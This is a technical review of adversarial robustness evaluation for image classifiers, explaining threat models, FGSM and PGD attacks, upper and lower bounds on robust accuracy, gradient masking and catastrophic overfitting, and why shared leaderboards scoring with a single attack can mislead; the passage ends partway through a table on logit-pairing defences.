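# Shared Leaderboards for Adversarial Robustness: Held-Out Attacks, Server-Side Scoring and the Limits of FGSM and PGD Accuracy

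## Adversarial examples and what a robustness score measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs (usually neural networks) that name what a picture shows. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that the network labels correctly and an altered copy that it labels as something else, although the two look identical to a person. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps giving the right answer under such changes, and a robustness leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their robustness.

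Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a label they chose. With such changes, they made AlexNet, an image classifier of the period, label a whole set of photographs as ostriches, though it had classified the originals correctly. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, whereas adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

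Random testing is a poor guide to the worst case. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion. Measuring robustness requires an attacker who deliberately searches for failures, and the score depends on how good that attacker is.

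### The threat model

Calling a model robust means little without a threat model, a statement of what the model is robust to. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker may seek any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, such as "ostrich" (a targeted attack). For the robustness scores discussed here, any wrong label counts as a failure.

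Capability means the set of changes the attacker may make. Write δ for a change to the image and Δ for the set of allowed changes. The usual way to define Δ is to choose a distance and a perturbation budget ε, and to allow every δ whose size is at most ε. Two distances dominate the image literature:

- Under the ℓ∞ distance, the size of δ is the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may move every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps between dark and bright.
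- Under the ℓ2 distance, the size of δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.5, the attacker may change one colour value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or spread the same budget thinly over the whole picture.

Images in CIFAR-10, a common test collection, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values per image. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over these values comes to about 2.3 steps per value, far less than the 8 steps the ℓ∞ budget allows. But the ℓ2 budget also allows one large change to a single value, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a score under one distance can't be read as a score under the other.

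A very small budget can be enough to fool an unprotected model. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of the classifier GoogLeNet by moving each colour value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which makes the test meaningless. Researchers pick the budget, ε, so that the true label should survive every allowed change.

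Researchers seem to accept that these sets are a simplification. A real attacker might rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes doesn't imply resistance to realistic attacks, but they defend the simplification because a model that can't resist these small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

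Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its parameters, for example from a downloaded model file, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs, such as the labels a web service returns for uploaded pictures. White-box access lets the attacker compute the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-size step in the direction of the gradient's signs, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle they borrow from cryptography.

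An attacker without white-box access can still try a transfer attack, which means making adversarial examples on another model, such as one they trained themselves, and using them on the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that success rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. When Szegedy and colleagues made examples that fooled one small digit network every time, the same images fooled a network with twice as many units per layer only 6.6% of the time and a simple linear classifier 28.9% of the time.

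The most popular defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made during the training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a mixture of ordinary digits and FGSM examples, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

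Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an image, y is its true label and L is the loss. The inner part looks for the most damaging allowed change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage from that change. In practice, an attack supplies the inner part and may miss the worst change, so training minimizes only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. For this reason, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, class adversarial training as a method that raises robustness without guaranteeing any.

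### Robust accuracy

The quantity everyone would like to know is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For a classifier f and n test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all } \delta\in\Delta\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if even one allowed δ violates it. Because δ can be zero, which leaves the image unchanged, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images the model classifies correctly.

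Robustness is hard to verify because it must hold for all allowed changes to an image. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 whole-number levels, from 8 below the original to 8 above. That allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures around one original, too many to test. Sampling doesn't solve the problem, because it works well for estimating an average but not for finding a maximum.

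Proving properties by reasoning about the network, instead of enumerating pictures, is also hard. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit therefore has two cases, and a straightforward proof about a network with n ReLUs may split into 2ⁿ sub-problems. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Katz and colleagues' own algorithm avoids many of the splits. They used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, about ten times larger than earlier methods could manage but still tiny compared with an image classifier. Verification software has improved since, but exact verifiers still need exponential time in the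 worst case, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes.

### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Computing the exact number is infeasible for large networks, so researchers run attacks. An attack takes an image x and returns some δ in Δ. If the model mislabels x + δ, the image scores 0, because the formula requires a correct label under every allowed change. If the model still labels x + δ correctly, that establishes very little, because the attack tried only some points in Δ and a harmful change may lie at one it never tried.

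Measured robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. These include every truly robust image, because no allowed change can make the model misclassify it. They may also include fragile images, for which such a change exists but the attack did not find it. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy on the test set.

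Take 100 test images. The classifier gets 90 right before any attack, and an attack breaks 30 of those 90. Sixty survive, so robust accuracy on this set is at most 60%. The experiment is equally compatible with 40%, or with zero. If another attack breaks five more, the ceiling drops to 55%. If it breaks none, the ceiling stays at 60%, and one has somewhat more reason to believe the number but no proof of it. (All this assumes that the attacks stayed within the budget, and it concerns these 100 images; a claim about images in general carries the usual sampling error on top.)

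Mądry and colleagues published a set of figures that shows the effect on a real model. They trained one CIFAR-10 network adversarially at ε = 8/255 and then tested it in several ways:

| Images shown to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| FGSM, using the model's own gradients | 56.1% |
| PGD with 7 steps, own gradients | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps, own gradients | 45.8% |
| PGD with 7 steps, made on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
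| PGD with 7 steps, made on a copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |

Every row of attacked images uses the same network and budget, so the network's robust accuracy on the test set is a single number. That number is at most 45.8%, and the higher figures are looser upper bounds on it.

Certified methods approach from below. They prove, for a given image, that no allowed change can alter the model's answer. Brau and colleagues explain a particularly cheap way to do this, for networks whose designers have capped how fast the output scores can change as the input changes. The cap is called the Lipschitz constant, L. For the ℓ2 distance, the label cannot change within a radius of

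$$\frac{\text{top score}-\text{runner-up score}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

With L = 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.2, the radius is about 0.57, which covers a budget of 0.5. With scores of 2.0 and 1.4, the radius is about 0.42, which is too small to certify the image at that budget, though the image may still be robust. A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong, so certified robust accuracy counts only images that are both correctly classified and certified at the full budget. If 40 of the 100 images in the earlier example qualified, robust accuracy on the set would be between 40% and 60%.

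That would be a much more informative report than "60%", but the lower bounds are often weak. Melis and colleagues observe that adversarially trained networks are hard to verify, while networks trained for easy verification often lose accuracy on ordinary images. A low certified score may reflect a fragile model or a loose proof. For this reason, the leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) present in *RobustBench* lists only upper bounds, which they consider typically much tighter.

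### Gradient masking, and two meanings of "the same attack"

Gradient masking can make a model's measured robustness far too high. It occurs when the model's gradients stop guiding the attack although adversarial examples still exist nearby. For example, if a classifier begins by rounding every colour value coarsely, a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. Yet a somewhat larger change, still within ε, may flip the label as easily as before. Kurakin and colleagues describe this as breaking the attacker's optimiser without substantially moving the boundaries between the classes. Adversarial training often produces gradient masking by accident. Attacks that don't use the model's gradients can expose it, so Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that images transferred from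 another model succeed less often than an attack with full access. The 2014 digit classifier fails that check. Examples made on the original, undefended model caused 19.6% errors on the adversarially trained one, against 17.9% for examples made with its own gradients, though the gap is too small to prove much.

Testing every model with "the same attack" can mean two things. An organiser may fix a procedure, such as PGD with 7 steps of a given size, and run it afresh on each submission using that submission's own gradients, or may show every model a fixed set of altered images made in advance without access to the submission. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, seven steps of PGD reduced their network's accuracy to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients. Accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the clean figure, on images made by running seven steps of PGD on an ordinarily trained copy.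 Both numbers are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, since all the images stay within the budget, but only the lower one comes from a search that used any information about the model under test. Even that procedure is not designed for the particular model, and it will find little if the gradients are masked.

### What a leaderboard adds

Before shared leaderboards, researchers who proposed a defence usually also chose the attacks used to test it. Kurakin and colleagues argue that such a test is not sufficient, even with a suite of attacks, because a new attack may work in a way the defender did not anticipate. Results are also hard to compare when each group sets its own test, since one group's 60% accuracy may come from a stronger attack or a smaller budget than another's. A shared leaderboard uses the same test images, budget and attack for every defence, and publishes a ranking. On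 RobustBench, the organisers also run the standard evaluation independently of the models' developers.

A shared leaderboard removes much of the noise from comparisons, but it still ranks models by upper bounds on their robust accuracy. Suppose model A scores 65% and model B scores 60% under the same attack, while their true robust accuracies are 50% and 58%. Even with correct scoring, the leaderboard ranks A first although B is more robust, because the attack worked less well on A. One model is certain to be more robust than another if its certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, exceeds the other's measured accuracy, but leaderboards that publish no lower bounds cannot show this. Otherwise, the higher-scoring model is more robust only if the attack's overestimate of its accuracy exceeds the overestimate for the other model by less than the gap between their scores.

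## Why accuracy against FGSM alone misleads

FGSM takes the least computation of any gradient attack because it computes only one gradient per image. Accuracy against FGSM overestimates robust accuracy by a few percentage points for some models and by nearly the whole score for others. A leaderboard that ran only FGSM could therefore rank a model with no robustness first. The error starts with an approximation inside the attack, and training a model on FGSM examples can make the error much larger.

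### Where the formula comes from

For an image x with true label y, FGSM adds the change

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL has one number per colour value, and the sign function replaces each number with +1 or −1. Every colour value therefore moves by the full budget ε, up if raising it increases the loss and down if lowering it does. The attacker then clips any value that has left the valid range.

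The formula is the exact answer to a simplified problem. Write g for the gradient at x, and treat the loss as a straight-line function of the change:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The first term doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker makes the sum as large as possible, with each δᵢ between −ε and ε. The ℓ∞ budget limits each colour value separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, which it reaches when δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). Doing this for every colour value gives the FGSM formula, which maximises the straight-line version of the loss within the budget. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|.

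Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that FGSM is sure to find the worst change if the loss gradient is constant throughout the allowed region. In a neural network the gradient varies from point to point, and a linear approximation of the loss usually gets worse with distance. FGSM computes the gradient only at the original image, then moves as far as the budget permits without testing any point in between. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, its change has an ℓ2 size of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

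### An example in one dimension

Suppose the attacker controls a single number δ between −1 and 1. The margin is the model's score for the right label minus its highest score for any other label, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. Let the margin be

$$m(\delta)=0.2-1.2\,\delta+1.4\,\delta^2$$

Without an attack, δ is 0, the margin is 0.2 and the model classifies the image correctly. The slope there is −1.2, so FGSM increases δ to its limit of 1. The straight-line approximation gives a margin of 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0, which would mean the attack succeeds. The actual margin is 0.4, twice what it was before the attack, so the image counts as robust.

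An attacker who takes steps of 0.2 and measures the slope again after each one gets a different result:

| δ | Margin | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | −0.64 |
| 0.4 | −0.056 | −0.08 |

Two steps are enough to fool the model. Every δ between about 0.23 and 0.63 does so, but FGSM stepped past that whole interval. A δ picked at random from the allowed range would have had a 20% chance of fooling the model.

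With half the budget, 0.5, FGSM would have reached a margin of −0.05 and succeeded, even though the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. Robust accuracy can never go up as the budget grows, so if a model's FGSM accuracy goes up with ε, FGSM must be missing adversarial examples at the larger budget.

Real networks can behave like this. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on FGSM examples with a fixed ε of 8/255 until its robustness collapsed, then attacked it with FGSM at many step sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255.

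Even on a model with no defence, FGSM misses many adversarial examples that a stronger attack finds. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports error rates of 63% to 69% under FGSM, for budgets between 2/255 and 32/255, on an ordinary classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A multi-step attack that pushed each image towards the label the model considered least likely produced an error rate of more than 99%. An FGSM-only test would have given an accuracy of about a third for a model that had almost no robustness.

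### Why training on FGSM makes the error systematic

Training on FGSM examples replaces the worst allowed perturbation in the adversarial training objective with the FGSM perturbation. The training loss can then be low because the model has become robust, or because its loss surface has bent so that the FGSM step no longer lands on an adversarial example. A low training loss doesn't distinguish these cases, and testing with FGSM repeats the measurement that training has already optimised.

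Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on batches of 32 images, half of which they replaced with adversarial versions, and tested it on 50,000 other images. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the model classified 76.6% of the unaltered images correctly, but 86.2% of the FGSM images at ε = 2/255 and 88.7% at ε = 8/255. At ε = 8/255, the attack had corrected the model's answer on at least 6,000 images. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the clean accuracy of 76.6% was a tighter upper bound than either FGSM result.

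They propose that label leaking explains the rise above clean accuracy. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of plus and minus signs it adds to the image carries information about the label, which a model can learn to use. In their experiments, the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the true label or took several steps. They therefore advise against evaluating robustness with FGSM and suggest one-step attacks based on the model's predicted label instead. That remedy looks doubtful because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes the same rise with attacks that never used the true label. It attributes the rise to one-step training, after which a step in the attack direction can lower the loss.

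Kurakin and colleagues ran their multi-step tests on a related model, trained on adversarial examples made with a single step towards the least likely label. At ε = 16/255, this training raised accuracy under the same one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%. Accuracy under the multi-step version rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%, so nearly all of the apparent gain depended on the attacker stopping after one step.

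Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined this model more closely and described what had gone wrong as a degenerate minimum of the training objective:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},\,y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The one-step attack produces a loss far below the highest loss possible within the allowed perturbations. On an ordinary Inception v3, it reached on average 19% of that highest loss, as estimated with a multi-step attack, and on an adversarially trained one only 7%. The trained model's gradients were larger than the ordinary model's, so its loss surface had not become flat, but they pointed in directions that did not help the attack.

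Tramèr and colleagues measured error rates on ImageNet at a budget of 16/256. Their adversarially trained model misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images and 26.6% of images altered by the one-step attack using its own gradients, so it appeared robust. The error rate rose to 36.3% on attack images made on an undefended network and transferred to the model. It reached 64.8% when they took a small random step away from the image before the gradient step, within the same total budget. The random step moved the attack out of the sharply curved region close to the image, where the gradient was misleading.

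The training had also made the attack weaker. One-step examples made on the trained model caused a 31.1% error rate on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples made on an ordinary Inception v3. If the model had only learned to resist strong examples, the examples made on it would still have fooled other networks.

Tramèr and colleagues also added the random step to training on MNIST digits. The resulting classifier got more than 90% right under the randomised one-step attack, but 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps.

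### Catastrophic overfitting

The move from real robustness to the degenerate solution can be sudden. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 for 30 epochs (passes over the data) and tested it using PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. It classified 85.18% of unaltered images correctly and 0.00% under PGD. In a similar run reported by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

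Before the jump, FGSM was a decent attack on this network, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. The loss surface then changed shape, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point in the allowed region around it. Within an epoch, the cosine between the two gradients fell from 0.95, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction, to 0.05, meaning they were nearly at right angles.

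The same collapse occurred even in a one-layer network with four filters (small pattern detectors that slide over the picture). One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't trace the collapse to individual filters.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the plain FGSM training, saving the model every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. In a run with coarser snapshots, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also measured training loss and robustness along a straight line from a running average of the model's parameters to the collapsed parameters. The loss varied by at most 7.5%, but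 the model lost about 70% of its robustness. The loss hardly changes in the direction that leads back, which would explain why training doesn't undo the collapse.

The table shows one-step and multi-step results side by side. The studies use different budgets and attacks, so the meaningful comparison is within each row.

| Model | One-step accuracy | Multi-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one-step training (Kurakin and colleagues) | 73.9% | 1.5% |
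| MNIST, randomised one-step training (Tramèr and colleagues) | over 90% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM training before the collapse (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 43.5% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-10, the same run after the collapse | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The last two rows use the same dataset and budget of 8/255. An FGSM leaderboard would rank the collapsed network 30 points above Mądry and colleagues' network, which was far more robust under PGD.

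### One-step training can still work

FGSM can still be useful for training. Wong and colleagues started each FGSM step from a random point in the allowed region, used a step size of 10/255, and clipped the result to the perturbation budget. This raised their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy against PGD from zero to 46.06%, with about 12 minutes of training. PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%. When they increased the FGSM step size to 16/255, accuracy against PGD collapsed again.

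They also trained two small networks on MNIST, one with randomised FGSM and the other with PGD, and used verification software to compute their exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, which is stronger evidence than accuracy against an attack. The FGSM-trained network scored 96.8% and the PGD-trained one 96.7%. So one-step training can produce real robustness, at least in small networks on an easy task.

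Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it exposed the model to a greater variety of changes, because plain FGSM almost always moves each colour value by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to changes of exactly ε per colour value. The restricted training gave 50.64% PGD accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety can't explain the benefit. They argue that the random start helps by making the average change smaller, which keeps the straight-line approximation accurate. Shortening the plain FGSM step to 7/255 worked about as well as adding a random start (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping).

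*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a third explanation, that success depends on recovering from collapses. In its experiment, plain FGSM training produced a robust model when each collapse was followed by a few batches of PGD training. The second and third explanations could both be right, since smaller steps may make collapses rarer and PGD batches may repair them. The random start still doesn't prevent collapse at larger budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but PGD accuracy was zero again at 10/255.

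Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when gradients at nearby points have different directions. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but training was about three times slower than with plain FGSM, which cancels much of the time saved.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an early sign of catastrophic overfitting is a few training images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. It proposes penalising such images during training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapsed model to one with a backdoor, in which a particular input pattern triggers a learned response. The comparison fits label leaking well, with the FGSM pattern as the trigger.

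Teymourian and colleagues vary the size of the training step according to how curved the loss is. They also track the cosine between the gradients before and after the attack step, both of which one-step training already computes. In the run they show, this cosine began to fall at batch 3775, about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

The broadest comparison comes from Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*. They reimplemented more than twenty fast training methods, most of them one-step, and trained them all on the same networks for 100 epochs without extra data. They then tested each method under PGD and stronger evaluations such as AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

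| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 42.99% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 49.15% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| LIET (one-step) | 80.68% | 56.69% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT (one-step) | 80.98% | 55.33% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| PGD | 85.35% | 48.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 55.05% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

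Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Whether they surpass it depends on which PGD row one picks. Weight averaging, which means keeping a running average of the model's parameters, adds about six points under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao describe it as common to all methods but list PGD training both with and without it, so the last row seems the fairer comparison. The best one-step methods come within half a point of it, at roughly 40% of the training time. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection, LIET finishes slightly ahead, with 19.88% against 19.77%. (LIET is Pan and Yao's own method, and they ran the comparison themselves, though they have published the code.)

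Plain FGSM doesn't score zero here, probably because of how Pan and Yao chose the final model. They kept the version with the highest PGD accuracy on a separate set of images, which excluded versions from after a collapse. Wong and colleagues took a similar precaution by stopping training as soon as PGD accuracy suddenly dropped.

The safeguards don't make one-step training reliable. ELLE, another one-step method, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce roughly those figures. NuAT, one of the best methods on CIFAR-10, scored 14.41% on the harder CIFAR-100, where LIET scored 26.64%.

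Pan has since proposed resetting the model's weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on the separate images drops too far. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it, and the AutoAttack score was 50.45%, practically equal to that of weight-averaged PGD training. But the reset fails for plain FGSM training because the average drifts along with the model.

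Pan and Yao publish no FGSM accuracies, and their table is no less useful without them. In training, FGSM only has to produce useful examples, and a stronger attack can check afterwards whether it did. In an evaluation, when FGSM misses an adversarial example, the score overstates the network's robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network had a fairly accurate FGSM score of 43.5% before its collapse and a worthless one of 86.7% after it, and PGD was needed to tell which score was reliable.

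### What an FGSM number is good for

Although a high FGSM score can't support a claim of robustness, a low one can refute it in seconds, because accuracy against FGSM is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

FGSM is also useful for finding faults in an evaluation. PGD with sensible settings should do at least as much damage as FGSM at the same budget, because it recomputes the gradient at each step. If accuracy is lower under FGSM than under PGD, something is wrong. The PGD code may contain a bug, or its steps may be too short. For example, seven steps of 1/255 from the original image can't reach the edge of an 8/255 budget. If neither is the case, the likely cause is gradient masking.

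Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern. On their adversarially trained Inception v3, a random step followed by one gradient step caused more errors than two gradient steps (64.8% against 58.3%), so the first gradient was less useful than a random direction. On the ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps caused more errors (86.3% against 80.0%). Two gradient steps were also the stronger attack on models trained with adversarial examples from several other networks, which suggests that this training had reduced the masking.

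It is also a warning sign if FGSM accuracy exceeds clean accuracy, as in label leaking, or rises with the budget. Neither check needs a second attack. During training, a widening gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy reveals catastrophic overfitting, provided the PGD run is long enough. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse, just as FGSM accuracy did.

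## Why accuracy against PGD alone misleads

PGD avoids FGSM's main fault by recomputing the gradient after every step. On many adversarially trained networks, the accuracy measured with PGD is within a few percentage points of that measured with the best known attacks, but on some other networks PGD misses almost every adversarial example. The result also depends on settings that the term "PGD accuracy" doesn't specify. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 model by Zhang and Xu using PGD with 100 iterations and five random starts, varying only the step size and the loss. The model's accuracy ranged from 46.72% to 71.69%, and a larger set of attacks reduced it to 36.45%.

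### How PGD works

Against an image x with true label y and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, PGD proceeds as follows:

1. **Random start.** Add a random number between −ε and ε to each colour value. (Some versions start from the unaltered image.)
2. **Signed step.** Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move each colour value by the step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. **Projection.** If a colour value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the nearest allowed value. Also clip it to the valid range.
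4. **Iteration.** Repeat the signed step and the projection a fixed number of times.
5. **Restarts.** Repeat the whole search from new random starts. The image counts as robust only if every search fails.

If Π stands for the projection, one iteration is

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD with one iteration, no random start and α = ε is FGSM. For an ℓ2 budget, PGD usually divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε.

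The evaluator also has to choose a loss and decide whether the attack is targeted. A targeted attack can be weak if the evaluator tries only one random wrong label, or strong if the evaluator tries many in turn.

### Steps that are too short or too long

The one-dimensional example used for FGSM shows how an attack can fail because its fixed step size is too small or too large. The margin there was 0.2 − 1.2δ + 1.4δ², with δ between −1 and 1, and every δ between about 0.23 and 0.63 fooled the model. Ten steps of 0.01 from zero reach only δ = 0.1, where the margin is still 0.094, though another 13 steps would succeed. A step of size 1 goes from 0 to 1, where the slope has the opposite sign, so the next step returns to 0. The search alternates between these two points however many iterations it runs.

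Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, appear to have encountered the short-step problem when attacking a small network that detects phishing web addresses. They ran PGD with ten steps of 0.01 at budgets of up to 0.30. Averaged over the budgets, accuracy was 72.5% under PGD and 61.0% under FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack. In a follow-up experiment, they traced the anomaly to the step size. Ten steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget, whereas FGSM always used the full budget.

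A better choice of step size would fix that test, but no single choice works for every model. Croce and Hein tried three step sizes on each of 43 models. Some of their results with the usual cross-entropy loss, 100 iterations and five random starts:

| CIFAR-10 model | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% |
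| Chan and colleagues | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% |

A step of 2ε is as long as the whole allowed range of a colour value. Each step therefore moves every value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range, so the attack tries only extreme images and never converges. Croce and Hein liken this to an informed random search. This step size is the worst choice for Mądry and colleagues' network but the best for Mustafa and colleagues', probably because the latter's defence has made the local gradients unhelpful. The identical figures for Atzmon and colleagues' model are instead caused by a saturated loss.

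### More iterations and more starts

More iterations do not necessarily make PGD a stronger attack, although evaluators often describe it by its iteration count, as in "PGD-20", which suggests that they do. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on four adversarially trained networks, with seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss generally levelled off after a few iterations. Only extremely short steps delayed the levelling off, and they led to no better results.

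Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, chose 20 iterations for a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, because the loss stopped rising before the twentieth. This is a sensible way to save computation. It suggests that further iterations from the same start would add little, but a search that began elsewhere or used another loss might still succeed. (For the robustness figures, Durgule used three random starts per image.)

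The number of starts was decisive for a defence called logit pairing. Logits are the raw scores a network computes for each label before converting them to probabilities. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to produce similar logits for pairs of images, such as an ordinary image and its adversarial version. They reported that accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet rose from 1.5% to 27.9%.

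Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested this family of defences with better-tuned attacks. Clean logit pairing uses pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both are cheap because they need no adversarial examples in training. On 1,000 MNIST digits, with a budget of 76.5/255 and step sizes also in units of 1/255, the results were:

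| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

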